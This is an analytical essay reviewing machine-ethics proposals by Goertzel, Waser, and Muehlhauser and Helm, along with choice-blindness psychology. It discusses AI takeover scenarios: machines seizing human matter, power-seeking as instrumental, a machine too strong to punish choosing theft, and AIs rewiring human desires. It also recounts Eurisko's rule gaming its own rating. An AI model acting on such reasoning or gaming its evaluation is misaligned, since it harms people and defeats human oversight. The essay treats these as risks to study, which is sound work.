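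Goertzel sees natural selection as an example of the same process. He defines a gene's potential as the number of copies in the distant future divided by the number now. If the number of copies grows by 10 per cent each generation, there will be about 117 for each present one after 50 generations, so short-term success is a good guide to long-term survival. Traits can also outlast the genes behind them. If a predator dies out, its prey remain, and another species may evolve similar hunting traits to catch them. He argues that compassion also spreads this way, because a compassionate creature does well among others like it.

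He acknowledges that the same creature does badly in "a community of nasty bastards". His reasoning therefore makes nastiness as self-sustaining as kindness, and a population's starting point may decide which one it ends up with. A pattern's tendency to continue also gives little reason to expect that a mind will want other minds to survive. Similar creatures often fight because they need the same food and mates.

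Goertzel calls his theory descriptive. It explains why some compassion exists but does not prescribe how much anyone should show. He expects any AI to be compassionate in this abstract sense, but he sees little hope that an AI with unlimited power would care "more than a little bit" about the particular patterns that are human beings. He proposes giving the machine so much room that even this small amount of care would be enough.

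Goertzel relies on the machine not needing our matter. This is far from the assumption Hibbard found in these proposals, that an AI's human values will stop it from harming people to get what it wants. Suppose people occupy one unit of matter, which is worth 0.1 to the machine if it leaves them alone and 1 if it uses the matter for its own patterns. If the machine has more matter than it can use, it loses nothing by leaving people alone, and 0.1 is reason enough to do so. If it can use every unit, it takes ours too, however large the universe is. A machine that valued growth as highly as Goertzel does might always have a use for one more unit.

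### Joy, growth and choice

Turning the theory into advice requires adding a system of values, and Goertzel had published his own eight months earlier. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asks what should guide a "transcension", a fundamental change in life and mind caused by technology. He proposes the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, which is to maximise happiness, growth and choice.

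He adds the values one at a time. Happiness alone might be greatest in a universe that was a single wave of bliss, with no thought or life as we know it. He therefore adds growth, an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe, which rules out unchanging bliss. But a machine that maximised only happiness and growth would probably not keep the human race, because people are far from maximally happy. So he adds choice, letting sentient beings decide their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation.

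In a later blog post, *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* (2011), Goertzel tries to explain why these values are fundamental. He says growth turns present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant. Choice turns future possibility into present actuality, because the seed could become many different plants and only some of them come about. He does not define joy, writing that "Joy just is." This gives a machine nothing to measure, whereas Hibbard's first design did measure happiness, though badly.

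The three values can conflict, so the machine must weigh them, and the weights may decide whether people survive. Suppose it scores two futures out of ten on each value:

| Future | Joy | Growth | Choice | Average of joy and growth | Average of all three | Average if choice counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry on as they are | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Happier, more inventive minds replace them | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

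Adding choice narrows the gap, but in this example people survive only if choice gets extra weight, and Goertzel doesn't set the weights. He also says that when two beings' choices conflict, the principle gives priority to the choice that brings more happiness and growth to the universe. If people want to keep the Earth and a happier, more inventive machine wants to rebuild it, this rule favours the machine.

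Goertzel considered putting choice first and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts. He decided against it because everyone might then retreat into a private video game forever, neither happy nor growing, and the principle would give no reason to object.

Goertzel acknowledges that the list reflects his own tastes, and someone who puts duty or tradition first has little reason to accept it. When Philip Sutton, who had read a draft, pointed out that the list omitted the preservation of what already exists, Goertzel replied that this was not very important to him personally. He also admits that individual choice, progress and pleasure are characteristically American values, though he suggests that the cultures leading the way to a transcension may have the philosophies best suited to it.

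### Would general principles last longer?

Goertzel also had a practical reason for wanting abstract principles. A machine that rewrites itself many times may lose its original goals. He thought a rule such as "Be nice to humans" was too specific to survive this, and that "humaneness", Yudkowsky's word for qualities such as compassion and curiosity that people wish they had more of, was too complicated and messy. He thought an abstract principle had a better chance, especially if it was an **attractor**, a pattern that tends to arise in a system from many starting points. Goertzel believed that joy, growth and choice were attractors in the universe at large, since evolution has produced increasingly complex creatures with stronger wills and, he thought, a greater capacity for joy.

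Goertzel presented this as an intuition and wanted to test it on simple self-modifying machines. Omohundro's later argument counts against it, because a machine that judges every change by its present goals has as much reason to protect a specific goal as a general one. A general principle might also survive while its meaning changed. Goertzel expected joy, growth and choice to begin with human meanings and to acquire "other, related groundings" as the machines changed, so a machine could eventually maximise a kind of joy that nobody today would recognise.

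An attractor is also not necessarily good. Goertzel accepted that a power-hungry AI might be an attractor too, but thought it unlikely to arise unless someone programmed it with a lust for power. Omohundro and Bostrom later argued that a machine would seek power as a means to almost any goal, which would make the danger much harder to avoid.

Goertzel planned both to teach his principles to Novamente, an AI system he and his colleagues were developing, and to build them into its design. For example, the system would reward its concept-forming process for concepts that contained a lot of new pattern and gave the machine positive feelings when it thought about them. The system's many semi-independent parts would make their own choices within limits. But the joy in this design is the machine's own, and letting its parts make choices doesn't ensure that the machine will respect people's choices.

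He wanted researchers to experiment with simpler machines and explain the results to the public before deciding whether to build this "AI Buddha". If self-modifying AI looked too dangerous, his alternative was an "AI Big Brother", a stable machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would keep human life much as it is and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology.

### A compact summary of what people want

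Goertzel also objected to humaneness because he disagreed with most of humanity. Most people think belief in God is a good part of human nature, but he considered it ethically undesirable and did not want to pass it on to machines. In an email, *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005), he dismissed ideas like Yudkowsky's as "highly science-fictional". He nevertheless later proposed a way of taking a machine's goals from humanity. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) presented his alternative to CEV, which he intended to keep much of CEV's spirit in a form that somebody might build.

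He groups a person's goals and beliefs together, because the meaning of a goal depends on what the person believes, and calls the result a "gobs", short for "goal and belief set". The machine searches for a new gobs that does well on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact.
- It is similar, on average, to the gobses of the people in the population.
- There is evidence for its beliefs.

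For example, suppose one person wants the town to build a hospital and a school, a second wants only the hospital, and a third wants only the school. Two of the three want a hospital, two want a school, and two oppose building both. A machine that adopted all three majority opinions would contradict itself. The consistent answers closest to the group's opinions are to build both, only the hospital or only the school, and these three are tied. The other criteria have to break the tie, perhaps with evidence that the town can afford only one building.

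Unlike CEV, the method counts what people actually choose. Goertzel rewrites Yudkowsky's story of Fred, who plans to kill Steve. In the new version, Fred wants to marry Susie, who unconsciously reminds him of his mother. If his attraction to his mother faded, the idea of marrying Susie would disgust him. Most people would object to a machine that discounted the marriage for that reason. Goertzel therefore counts both the marriage and the murder as part of Fred's volition.

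The murder should still drop out of the final gobs, because few people want it and it does not fit a compact summary of what everyone else wants. This offers little protection against a hatred that most people share. Goertzel admits that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He suggests considering only the views people hold in a reflective state of mind, which would exclude views held in a rage.

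Goertzel defends counting people's present choices by arguing that growing out of one's illusions is part of being human. He thinks Fred should find out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. The machine's summary would change as people changed, while CEV would give them a world designed for what they were expected to become. Goertzel also has some technical evidence from using a reasoning program to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time. The program sometimes finished very far from where it had started, even though a consistent set of beliefs was nearby. He suspects that extrapolating a person's wishes might go astray in a similar way, though he notes that the two processes differ.

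His method leaves many settings open, including how to calculate the average. Suppose one candidate gobs matches two people's exactly but is 6 units away from a third person's, while another is 3 units away from everyone's. The first has the lower average distance, 2 against 3. If the machine averages the squares of the distances instead, the second has the lower average, 9 against 12. Goertzel calls this flexibility "a feature not a bug" and expects that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone stated it as precisely. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, but the settings still require moral decisions. Even whether belief in God survived would depend on the theory of evidence the designers chose.

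### Teaching a machine ethics

The 2010 method fits Hibbard's description much better than the essay he listed, and it became part of a wider plan in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can guarantee that an AGI will be friendly to people, so they look for ways to make it more likely.

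Their first two measures are to build a machine that can understand ethics in all the ways people do, and to teach it in all of those ways. They associate six kinds of memory with six kinds of ethical understanding, and each has a suitable form of teaching:

| Memory | What it contributes to ethics | How to teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Judging a situation by similar ones in the past | Acting out scenes |
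| Sensorimotor | Feeling what someone else feels | Pictures or sounds that recreate an experience |
| Declarative | Reasoning about right and wrong | Language |
| Procedural | Habits of doing right | Demonstration |
| Attentional | Noticing when ethics matters | Pointing things out |
| Intentional | Managing one's own goals | Explaining one's goal |

The lessons should suit the machine's stage of development. Lecturing it on the nature of justice is useless before it has learned to share. Teachers must also follow their own principles, or the machine will see that their actions contradict their words. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach characters controlled by OpenCog, their open-source AI system, in a virtual world. At the time, however, they had not chosen the characters' goals, such as getting energy and seeking company, to promote friendliness, so the experiments did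 not test whether moral lessons would last.

A third measure is to give the machine a few stable top-level goals from which it works out the rest. Goertzel and Pitt suggest connecting each of these goals to a network of related concepts, so that if the machine deleted a goal, something of it would remain. In 2004 Goertzel had expected a messy network of values to be less durable than a simple principle, but now he was using a network to protect the goals.

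The goals themselves would come from people. Goertzel and Pitt rename his method "coherent blended volition" because they don't want just an average of people's views. They want people who disagree to explore possible futures together in detail, a technique they say helped South Africa end apartheid peacefully. The result should be a new position that each side agrees keeps enough of the essence of its own. People would do the reflecting that a program does in CEV, and they could object along the way. But one group could refuse every compromise. Goertzel and Pitt hope to use the internet for these discussions, but concede that it encourages people to talk mostly to those who already agree with them.

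They favour developing AGI in the open, so that as many people as possible can examine it. Bostrom came closer to the opposite view. In Goertzel's (2015) account of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wanted heavy regulation and was prepared to restrict the work to a small group of government-approved researchers.

### Waser's definition of morality

Waser borrows a definition from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote with Selin Kesebir in 2010 that the function of morality is "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". This defines morality by its function and leaves open which acts are right. Different societies can therefore have different moral codes that serve the same function, and a society that included machines could have its own.

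Waser was developing similar ideas before he adopted Haidt's wording. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser, 2010) proposes a hierarchy of motives with a fixed goal at the top that is "optimal for all", including the machines. The reflexes and emotions at the bottom are meant to keep the machine's behaviour reasonably good even if it is immature, faulty or under attack. Waser called his approach "rational universal benevolence" in the title of his 2011 paper. His LessWrong post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* reduces it to three instructions: don't be selfish, don't be short-sighted or over-optimise, and advance all conscious goals. The third gives equal weight to one's own goals and other people's, and to the number of goals and their diversity.

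Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, combines Haidt's definition with moral emotions. The "seed" is a machine that knows just enough to learn the rest as a person would. Waser wants it to have emotions that can overrule its reasoning, because people are good at reasoning their way to excuses. He thinks people behave well largely because they can't switch off guilt and shame.

As evidence that a machine shouldn't be able to do so either, he cites Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb and rated how useful they were. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, reported in 1983 that one rule had reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to put some of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it. That worked for Eurisko, but Omohundro doubts that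 such barriers would stop a more capable machine.

### Why cooperation pays, and when it doesn't

Omohundro had warned that, without explicit goals to the contrary, AIs would behave like human sociopaths when pursuing resources. Waser replied in 2008 that humans are a counterexample, since they are intelligent, have goals and mostly cooperate. He argued that any machine with enough foresight would realise that ignoring other people's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* he added that a rational community will help its ethical members and punish the rest, if only by refusing to help them. He concluded that being ethical is the best way for an agent to get what it wants.

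Waser's argument requires the machine to have foresight, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a machine earns 3 units in every period in which it cooperates with a community. It can seize 5 units instead, but the community will then stop helping, and the machine will earn only 1 unit in each later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 and theft is worth 5 + 9 = 14, so the machine cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and theft about 5.4, so the machine steals.

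It also requires the community to be able to punish the machine. In 2010 Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman raised the possibility of an AI so powerful that people could not threaten it. With γ at 0.9, if the machine in the example can seize 5 units in every period, theft is worth 50 and cooperation is worth 30. Theft is also the better choice for a machine that people can punish, if it can earn more than about 2.8 units per period after everyone has turned against it.

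The human example doesn't help here, because no one person is strong enough to do without everyone else. Goertzel and Pitt point out that people with great power and no oversight often abuse that power. Waser himself complains of corporations that behave like sociopaths, and this behavior hasn't stopped them from growing immense.

Waser replies that a group of diverse minds does better than a single enormous one, citing Scott Page's work on diversity. He concludes that sociability will "always *eventually*" be the stronger drive, even in a machine that nobody can threaten. For example, if cooperation were worth 6 units per period and domination 5, the machine would cooperate without any threat of punishment. But the machine might get the same benefit by building many different machines, so this does not show that it needs people.

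He also concedes that a badly designed machine could remain sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. He therefore doesn't rely on self-interest alone and adds an unbreakable emotional rule that no self will want to be without a peer. This rule would stop machines from trying to become the one that Fox and Shulman describe, but only if every powerful machine had it. His argument about rational cooperation gives a designer who wants to dominate no reason to include the rule.

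Goertzel and Pitt likewise hope that a community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that began to go wrong. They admit that the community would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more intelligent than the others and changed its values. They recommend keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow and people closely involved, which again depends on every developer being patient.

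### Why Waser rejects Yudkowsky's approach

Yudkowsky wanted to make friendliness a machine's single highest goal, with all its other goals depending on it. Waser thinks this would work only if the goal never contradicted itself, nothing interfered from outside, and nobody could replace the goal, accidentally or maliciously. He thinks having many different minds would be much safer. He also thinks it is reckless to trust an AI to be friendly while it is still working out what friendliness means. Hibbard has a similar worry about how CEV would get started.

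Yudkowsky and Waser also disagree about how far we can predict what a machine will want. Yudkowsky says the range of possible minds is so large that we can't make reliable predictions about nonhuman ones. Waser suspects that few of these minds would be stable. He wants to build a fairly humanlike one because we know more about minds like ours, though he warns that the resemblance could hide dangers, since a machine, unlike a person, might be able to rewrite itself completely.

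Waser's main objection is moral. As he reads Yudkowsky, the AI would always put human needs before those of machines, and would save humanity no matter how many other civilisations it had to sacrifice. Waser calls this selfish and thinks it would put humanity in more danger by making humans look immoral to others. He would extend CEV to every self, whatever it is made of.

Yudkowsky could answer that CEV does not require a machine to put people first. If people who knew more would care about other minds, the machine would care about them too. Waser strengthens this reply by claiming in a LessWrong post that CEV converges on an ethics of cooperation much like his. If he is right, CEV produces the result he wants, but otherwise people would reject his principle after thinking it over, and a machine that followed it would be imposing it on them.

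### From a principle to a number

Hibbard believes that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that machines should learn them statistically instead. This is a problem for Waser because a machine can't calculate with "cooperative social life" until somebody defines it. Making a principle more abstract can also remove its ethical content. Goertzel discusses a rule suggested by Rafal Smigrodzki, "Find rules that will be accepted", which requires minds that can accept or refuse. Smigrodzki later generalised it to require only rules that achieve their own goals, and Goertzel points out that this version would admit a system that appeals only to psychopaths.

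Waser tries to make his principle measurable. He lists aims that help with nearly any other goal: self-improvement, rationality, avoiding counterfeit satisfaction, survival, efficient use of resources, community and reproduction. The machine would judge an action by how much it helped or hindered other individuals in pursuing these aims. Suppose taking a hospital's computers for research would lower the patients' survival score by 8 and raise the efficiency score of researchers elsewhere by 10. The total is +2, so the machine would take the computers. If survival counted double, the total would be -6 and it would refuse. Someone must still choose these weights, and that choice is a moral judgement.

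He has a partial answer to the hospital case. Because nobody can predict consequences reliably, he wants the machine to score each kind of action by its average effects and to follow rules much of the time. If taking equipment from hospitals usually does great harm, the machine should be reluctant to do it even when one calculation comes out slightly positive. He also says that his method can model the very different moralities of political groups. That may help people understand those groups, but a method that can reproduce every group's morality does not determine which one the machine should have.

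### What people might refuse

A principle meant for all minds may permit things that people would hate. Haidt's definition alone would allow a rigid caste system if it restrained selfishness and kept people cooperating. Waser could reply that his third goal gives everyone's aims equal weight, but that includes the aims of machines, which may far outnumber people. He objects to saving humanity no matter how much it harms others, so he would presumably accept some outcomes in which humanity loses. Hibbard's description no longer fits him here, because his machine might knowingly do what people dislike when morality required it.

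Goertzel even finds some beauty in the idea of a species that recognises its time is over and chooses to end itself. He says he is being intentionally outrageous, that he doesn't want humanity to do this, and that he would never act against his own species. His principle also counts against destroying anyone without their permission, but this is only one of its three values.

Goertzel proposes a transcension that makes every possible effort to let people continue living on Earth as they do now, if they wish, but he doesn't believe anyone can guarantee this. That leaves him three options: lying about the risk, going ahead against most people's wishes, or persuading them that the rewards justify the risk. He chooses persuasion because his principle values choice. His proposal therefore depends on what people today are willing to accept, although he had wanted a principle that did not depend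 on human opinion.

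## Muehlhauser and Helm: why human values are hard to write down

Goertzel and Waser each hoped to base a machine's ethics on a few general principles. In the chapter *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (which Hibbard lists as "The singularity and machine ethics"), Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that nobody yet knows how to write down what people value. They start with thought experiments, then turn to psychology and neuroscience for firmer evidence.

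### The Golem Genie

In their chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm call a superintelligent machine a "superoptimizer" because people associate the word "intelligence" with good qualities such as honesty. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than we are, partly because criminality correlates with low IQ among humans. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that a machine's intelligence is only its ability to achieve its goals in many environments, so whatever connects IQ and crime in people need not apply to it.

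Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years for a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If the reader has none to offer, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told and might polish a dish until it is as thin as paper. Because the genie is immensely powerful, it reaches its goals by means nobody expected. It also takes instructions literally, without the common sense that people use to fill the gaps.

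Fifty years may not be enough time to find the right moral principles, since philosophers have argued about morality for over two thousand years, and critics have answered each theory with a case where it leads to a repugnant conclusion. For example, a strict theory of duty might forbid someone who has promised to be at lunch from stopping to save the victim of a car crash. A person who believes the theory will probably stop anyway, but the genie would follow the theory and leave the victim.

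### One theory after another

Muehlhauser and Helm first consider a machine that follows hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure matters. The machine might fill its part of the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. What it does depends on how the programmers define pleasure. According to research cited in the chapter, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation. If the programmers use this definition, the machine could alter our brains to put the maximum gloss on one easily supplied experience, such as lying on the ground. If they define pleasure as any reward signal, it could build trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest number it can hold.

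Negative utilitarianism tells the machine to minimise suffering instead. It would then kill everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that if a machine is designed to satisfy people's desires, changing those desires may be easier than fulfilling them. One person's desires are often inconsistent, so no world can satisfy them all, and different people's desires also conflict. If two players want to win the same chess tournament, the machine can satisfy only one of them, unless it rewires both to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

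Rules work no better, according to the chapter. They may conflict, and sometimes every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, Muehlhauser and Helm expect the machine to find a way around them, as Omohundro had warned. If the rules are part of its goals, somebody has to define "harm" and "human", and defining harm as pain raises the same problems as a goal based on pleasure.

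The last candidate is a machine that works out general principles from examples of ethical behaviour, as the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1982. Muehlhauser and Helm object that it may learn the wrong principle, citing the story of a network that was trained to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the weather instead. In their version, the tanks appear in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud. Yudkowsky's version has the weather the other way round, and the discrepancy fits his suspicion that the story is a fable.

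These failures have two different causes. Negative utilitarianism itself implies killing everyone, however well the programmers define suffering. A rule against harming humans may fail only because its terms are poorly defined, so better definitions could help. The chapter does not distinguish between these causes, and it tests only simple theories. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every theory would fail, and they leave many others, including virtue ethics and contract theories, for readers to test.

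A convinced hedonist could also accept the universe of tiny blissful minds. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that most of us recoil from it, which suggests that we value things besides pleasure. Their argument therefore depends on people's reactions to imaginary cases, which Muehlhauser and Helm call "intuition pumps" that need support from science.

### The experiment with swapped faces

Muehlhauser and Helm's main psychological evidence is an experiment that used a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a picture and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six trials, he secretly handed over the rejected face, using a second card hidden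 behind each picture.

Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The researchers excluded two people who had seen through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 per cent) at the time. Counting every later claim to have noticed, including doubtful ones, brought the total to no more than 26 per cent. Participants did not notice more swaps when the two faces were less alike. When the researchers described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted the swaps.

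Participants who did not object to the swap defended faces they had rejected with as much detail, emotion and confidence as faces they had chosen, and at the same length. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde might say they preferred dark hair. Johansson and colleagues named the effect **choice blindness**.

Muehlhauser and Helm report the main result correctly but get some details wrong. They describe the participants as male, although 70 of the 120 were women. They also say that people who had chosen a solemn-faced woman gave reasons such as "I like her smile." In the closest example in the text of the original article, the participant instead chose a smiling woman, received a solemn one and gave the smile as the reason. Johansson and colleagues count this as a truthful report, because it can only describe the original choice.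 If the chapter's example came from this case, Muehlhauser and Helm wrongly presented it as evidence that the participant's real reason had been lost.

### Whether the effect has held up

Other researchers have repeatedly found choice blindness. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues ran a computerised version of the experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who reported 27 of 160 swaps (17 per cent) at the time. (They misquote the original study's 26 per cent of swaps as 26 per cent of participants.) Shortly afterwards, participants preferred their original choice by a smaller margin if the computer had swapped it, but this difference had disappeared about two weeks later.

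Caring more about a choice does not always help people notice that it has been swapped. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, when the choice was relevant to them, adolescents noticed about 11 per cent of swaps at the time, compared with about 10 per cent when it was not.

The effect extends to moral opinions, which matter more for a machine's goals than a taste in faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A slip of paper then came away from the questionnaire and reversed the meaning of some statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid government surveillance of e-mail now appeared to want to permit it. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of two reversed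 opinions, and many argued fluently for it. People who said they held strong moral views were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants noticed more often when they had strongly agreed or disagreed with the particular statement, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their rating was at either end of the scale.

The most serious challenge comes from Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), who suspected in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people notice many swaps and keep quiet. They tested 64 people in two computerised experiments. Each person made 30 choices, and the computer showed the wrong picture after eight of them. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time, but could pick out 84 per cent after learning about the trick. Their pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise,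 at swaps they had not mentioned. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

Over both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they did not report. With colour photographs, people later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported. But with black-and-white pictures of women's faces, which are closer to the original pictures, they identified only 20 of 68, although their pupils widened for these swaps too. The researchers accept that their results may not fully carry over to experiments that use conjuring tricks, where people may doubt their own memory instead of the computer.

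People do go along with choices they did not make, but it is no longer clear how often they fail to notice. Even those who notice nothing may keep their original preference. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, then showed them three of their ratings, each altered by three points. The participants missed nearly 41 per cent of these changes. When later told that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the false rating in only 3 per cent of cases.

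The explanations are the main problem for a programmer who wants to write values into a machine, because the programmer has to rely on what people say they want and why. In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, most of the participants who never reported a swap admitted that they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. Whether people do this knowingly or not, a listener may be unable to tell an invented reason from a true one. But the experiments do not show that people have no preferences. The participants had chosen one of the faces, and a record of their choices would have been more reliable than their explanations.

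This distinction also helps defend part of Muehlhauser and Helm's first argument, which relies on people's horror at a universe of tiny blissful minds. Relying on that horror seems odd if people cannot be trusted to know their own values. But the horror is more like choosing a face than explaining the choice, so it may be good evidence that something is wrong with that universe without showing clearly what. The experiment with moral opinions weakens this defence, since many people accepted a reversed judgement as well as a false reason.

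Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. When researchers showed the command "walk" to his right hemisphere alone, he got up and walked away. When asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. This answer came from his left hemisphere, which had not seen the command. They also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread or a faint bad odour affected moral judgements. Experiments like these need more caution than the chapter gives them. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Literature Review*, which surveys what AI safety researchers had written about human values up to the start of 2019, reports a warning from Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay that the difficulty of reproducing results in psychology makes it hard to know which account of human values is correct.

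### Several valuation systems in one brain

People might not know their values even if those values were simple. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore turn to neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. Economists had long said that people behave only as if they were maximising utility. Neuroscientists then found neurons in primates whose firing rates correspond to the expected value of each available action. This might suggest that the brain contains a utility function that researchers could read.

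Human values are hard to write down because at least two systems produce them. The model-free system works by habit, favouring whatever has brought a reward before, even if the situation has changed. The model-based system predicts the results of an action and judges them against a goal. In a blog post that Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, Muehlhauser adds a third, the Pavlovian system, which works more like a reflex. Values also shift with circumstances, such as what a person is looking at or believes she owns.

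Suppose a woman has always drunk coffee in the evening but has learned that it keeps her awake. Her model-based system gives tea a value of 6 and coffee 4, while her habit system gives tea 3 and coffee 9. When she is rested, habit has a weight of 0.2, so tea scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, coffee scores 5.0, and she drinks tea. When she is tired, the two systems have equal weight, so coffee scores 6.5, tea scores 4.5, and she drinks coffee. No single set of values for tea and coffee explains both choices, even though the values in each system stay the same.

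Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen published a method in 2004 for learning a utility function from inconsistent behaviour by treating the inconsistencies as random departures from a true function. If the woman is tired on six evenings out of ten, someone using this method may conclude that she prefers coffee and sometimes slips. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest using neuroscience to predict when habit is overriding the model-based system, and taking the utility function from the model-based system alone. They think that system may contain a "hidden" utility function that people would endorse if they understood their own brains.

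Muehlhauser and Helm present this as a possibility, but the model-based system's being better at predicting consequences does not make its goals better. Someone may carefully plan revenge but hold back out of a habit of kindness. To decide which system represents her values, the researcher needs to know which one she would endorse on reflection, which is what the method was supposed to help discover. The finding does count against simply copying values from choices, since it gives a reason why a healthy, well-informed person's choices might contradict one another.

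### Complexity and the cost of leaving something out

Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify". A year earlier, in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), Yudkowsky again objected to short lists of principles. He added that values are fragile, so an error in one of them may ruin the result. Turchin and Denkenberger report that he compared this to dialing a telephone number, where getting one digit wrong connects the caller to a completely different person.

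Whether one omission is as bad as this depends on how values combine. Suppose a machine has ten units of resources to divide between pleasure and variety, but its programmers forgot variety, so it spends all ten on pleasure. If the worth of the result is the product of the two amounts, an even split is worth 5 × 5 = 25, while the machine's plan, endless repetition of one pleasant moment, is worth 10 × 0 = 0. If the worth is instead the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, the even split is worth about 4.5 and the machine's plan about 3.2, a loss of less than a third. Yudkowsky's comparison fits values that depend on one another, as pleasure and variety plausibly do, but it does not show that all values are like this. The loss is also smaller if the machine lacks the power to put everything into one value.

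The complexity of values is also different from disagreement about what the word "values" means. Turchin and Denkenberger cover accounts by 22 authors (21 according to their text, rather than their abstract), and these differ greatly. They sort the accounts by how complex each makes human values, and by whether it places values inside the brain or in behaviour such as choice and approval.

Sarma and Hay begin with seven emotional systems that people share with other mammals, including fear, care and play, and add human reasoning and culture. Kaj Sotala proposes that values are concepts formed from situations in which a person has received rewards. The economist Robin Hanson thinks most of the values people profess are excuses for seeking status. Paul Christiano largely avoids the question of what values are by having a machine do what a person would approve of after long thought. Sabrina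 Kavanagh and two co-authors separate liking, wanting and approving, which can conflict in the same person. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette that she neither enjoys nor approves of.

Turchin and Denkenberger take the number of well-supported theories as a sign that human values are hard to define. Some of the disagreement may arise only because the theorists are answering different questions. Hanson explains why people talk as they do, while Christiano wants something a machine can use. Vanessa Kosoy, another author in the survey, believes the concept of human values is clear enough for practical work. She compares it to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use successfully without deciding exactly which particles belong to the sun. But the comparison works only if the doubtful cases make little difference, whereas a powerful machine that treated status as the main human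 value would act very differently from one that relied on approval.

### What people would want after reflection

Muehlhauser and Helm begin with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, instead of trying to write all this complexity down. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of an addict who wishes not to want the drug. In one of Muehlhauser and Helm's examples, a sociopath named Anthony reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people.

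The chapter therefore recommends ideal preference theories, a family that includes Yudkowsky's CEV and earlier work by philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Like Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm hope for moral progress and for more agreement between people. They add that reflection might remove contradictions within a person's values and even make those values simpler, and so easier to give to a machine. For example, someone who could choose her own preferences might stop craving ice cream.

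The last hope is doubtful because reflection can add values as well as remove them, as when someone studies music and begins to care about differences she could not hear before. In their example of agreement, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and their desires might converge if both learned that neither exists. But this assumes the answer to the question that divides them, and two people who lose their faith may still want quite different lives.

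Muehlhauser and Helm concede that their approach does not solve the problem of specifying people's present values. Extrapolation starts from those values, so an error in describing Anthony's current desires may grow as the machine works out what he would want later. They also leave open which method to use and how to overcome CEV's other practical difficulties.

### Objections to ideal advisers

Many of these theories imagine an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of a person, whose advice determines what is good for that person. David Sobel, whom the chapter cites, argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that such an adviser may be impossible. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what living each one is like, and some experiences are possible only for someone who has not had certain others. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who does not know what other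 ways of living are open to her. An adviser who remembers many other lives cannot know first-hand what hers is like.

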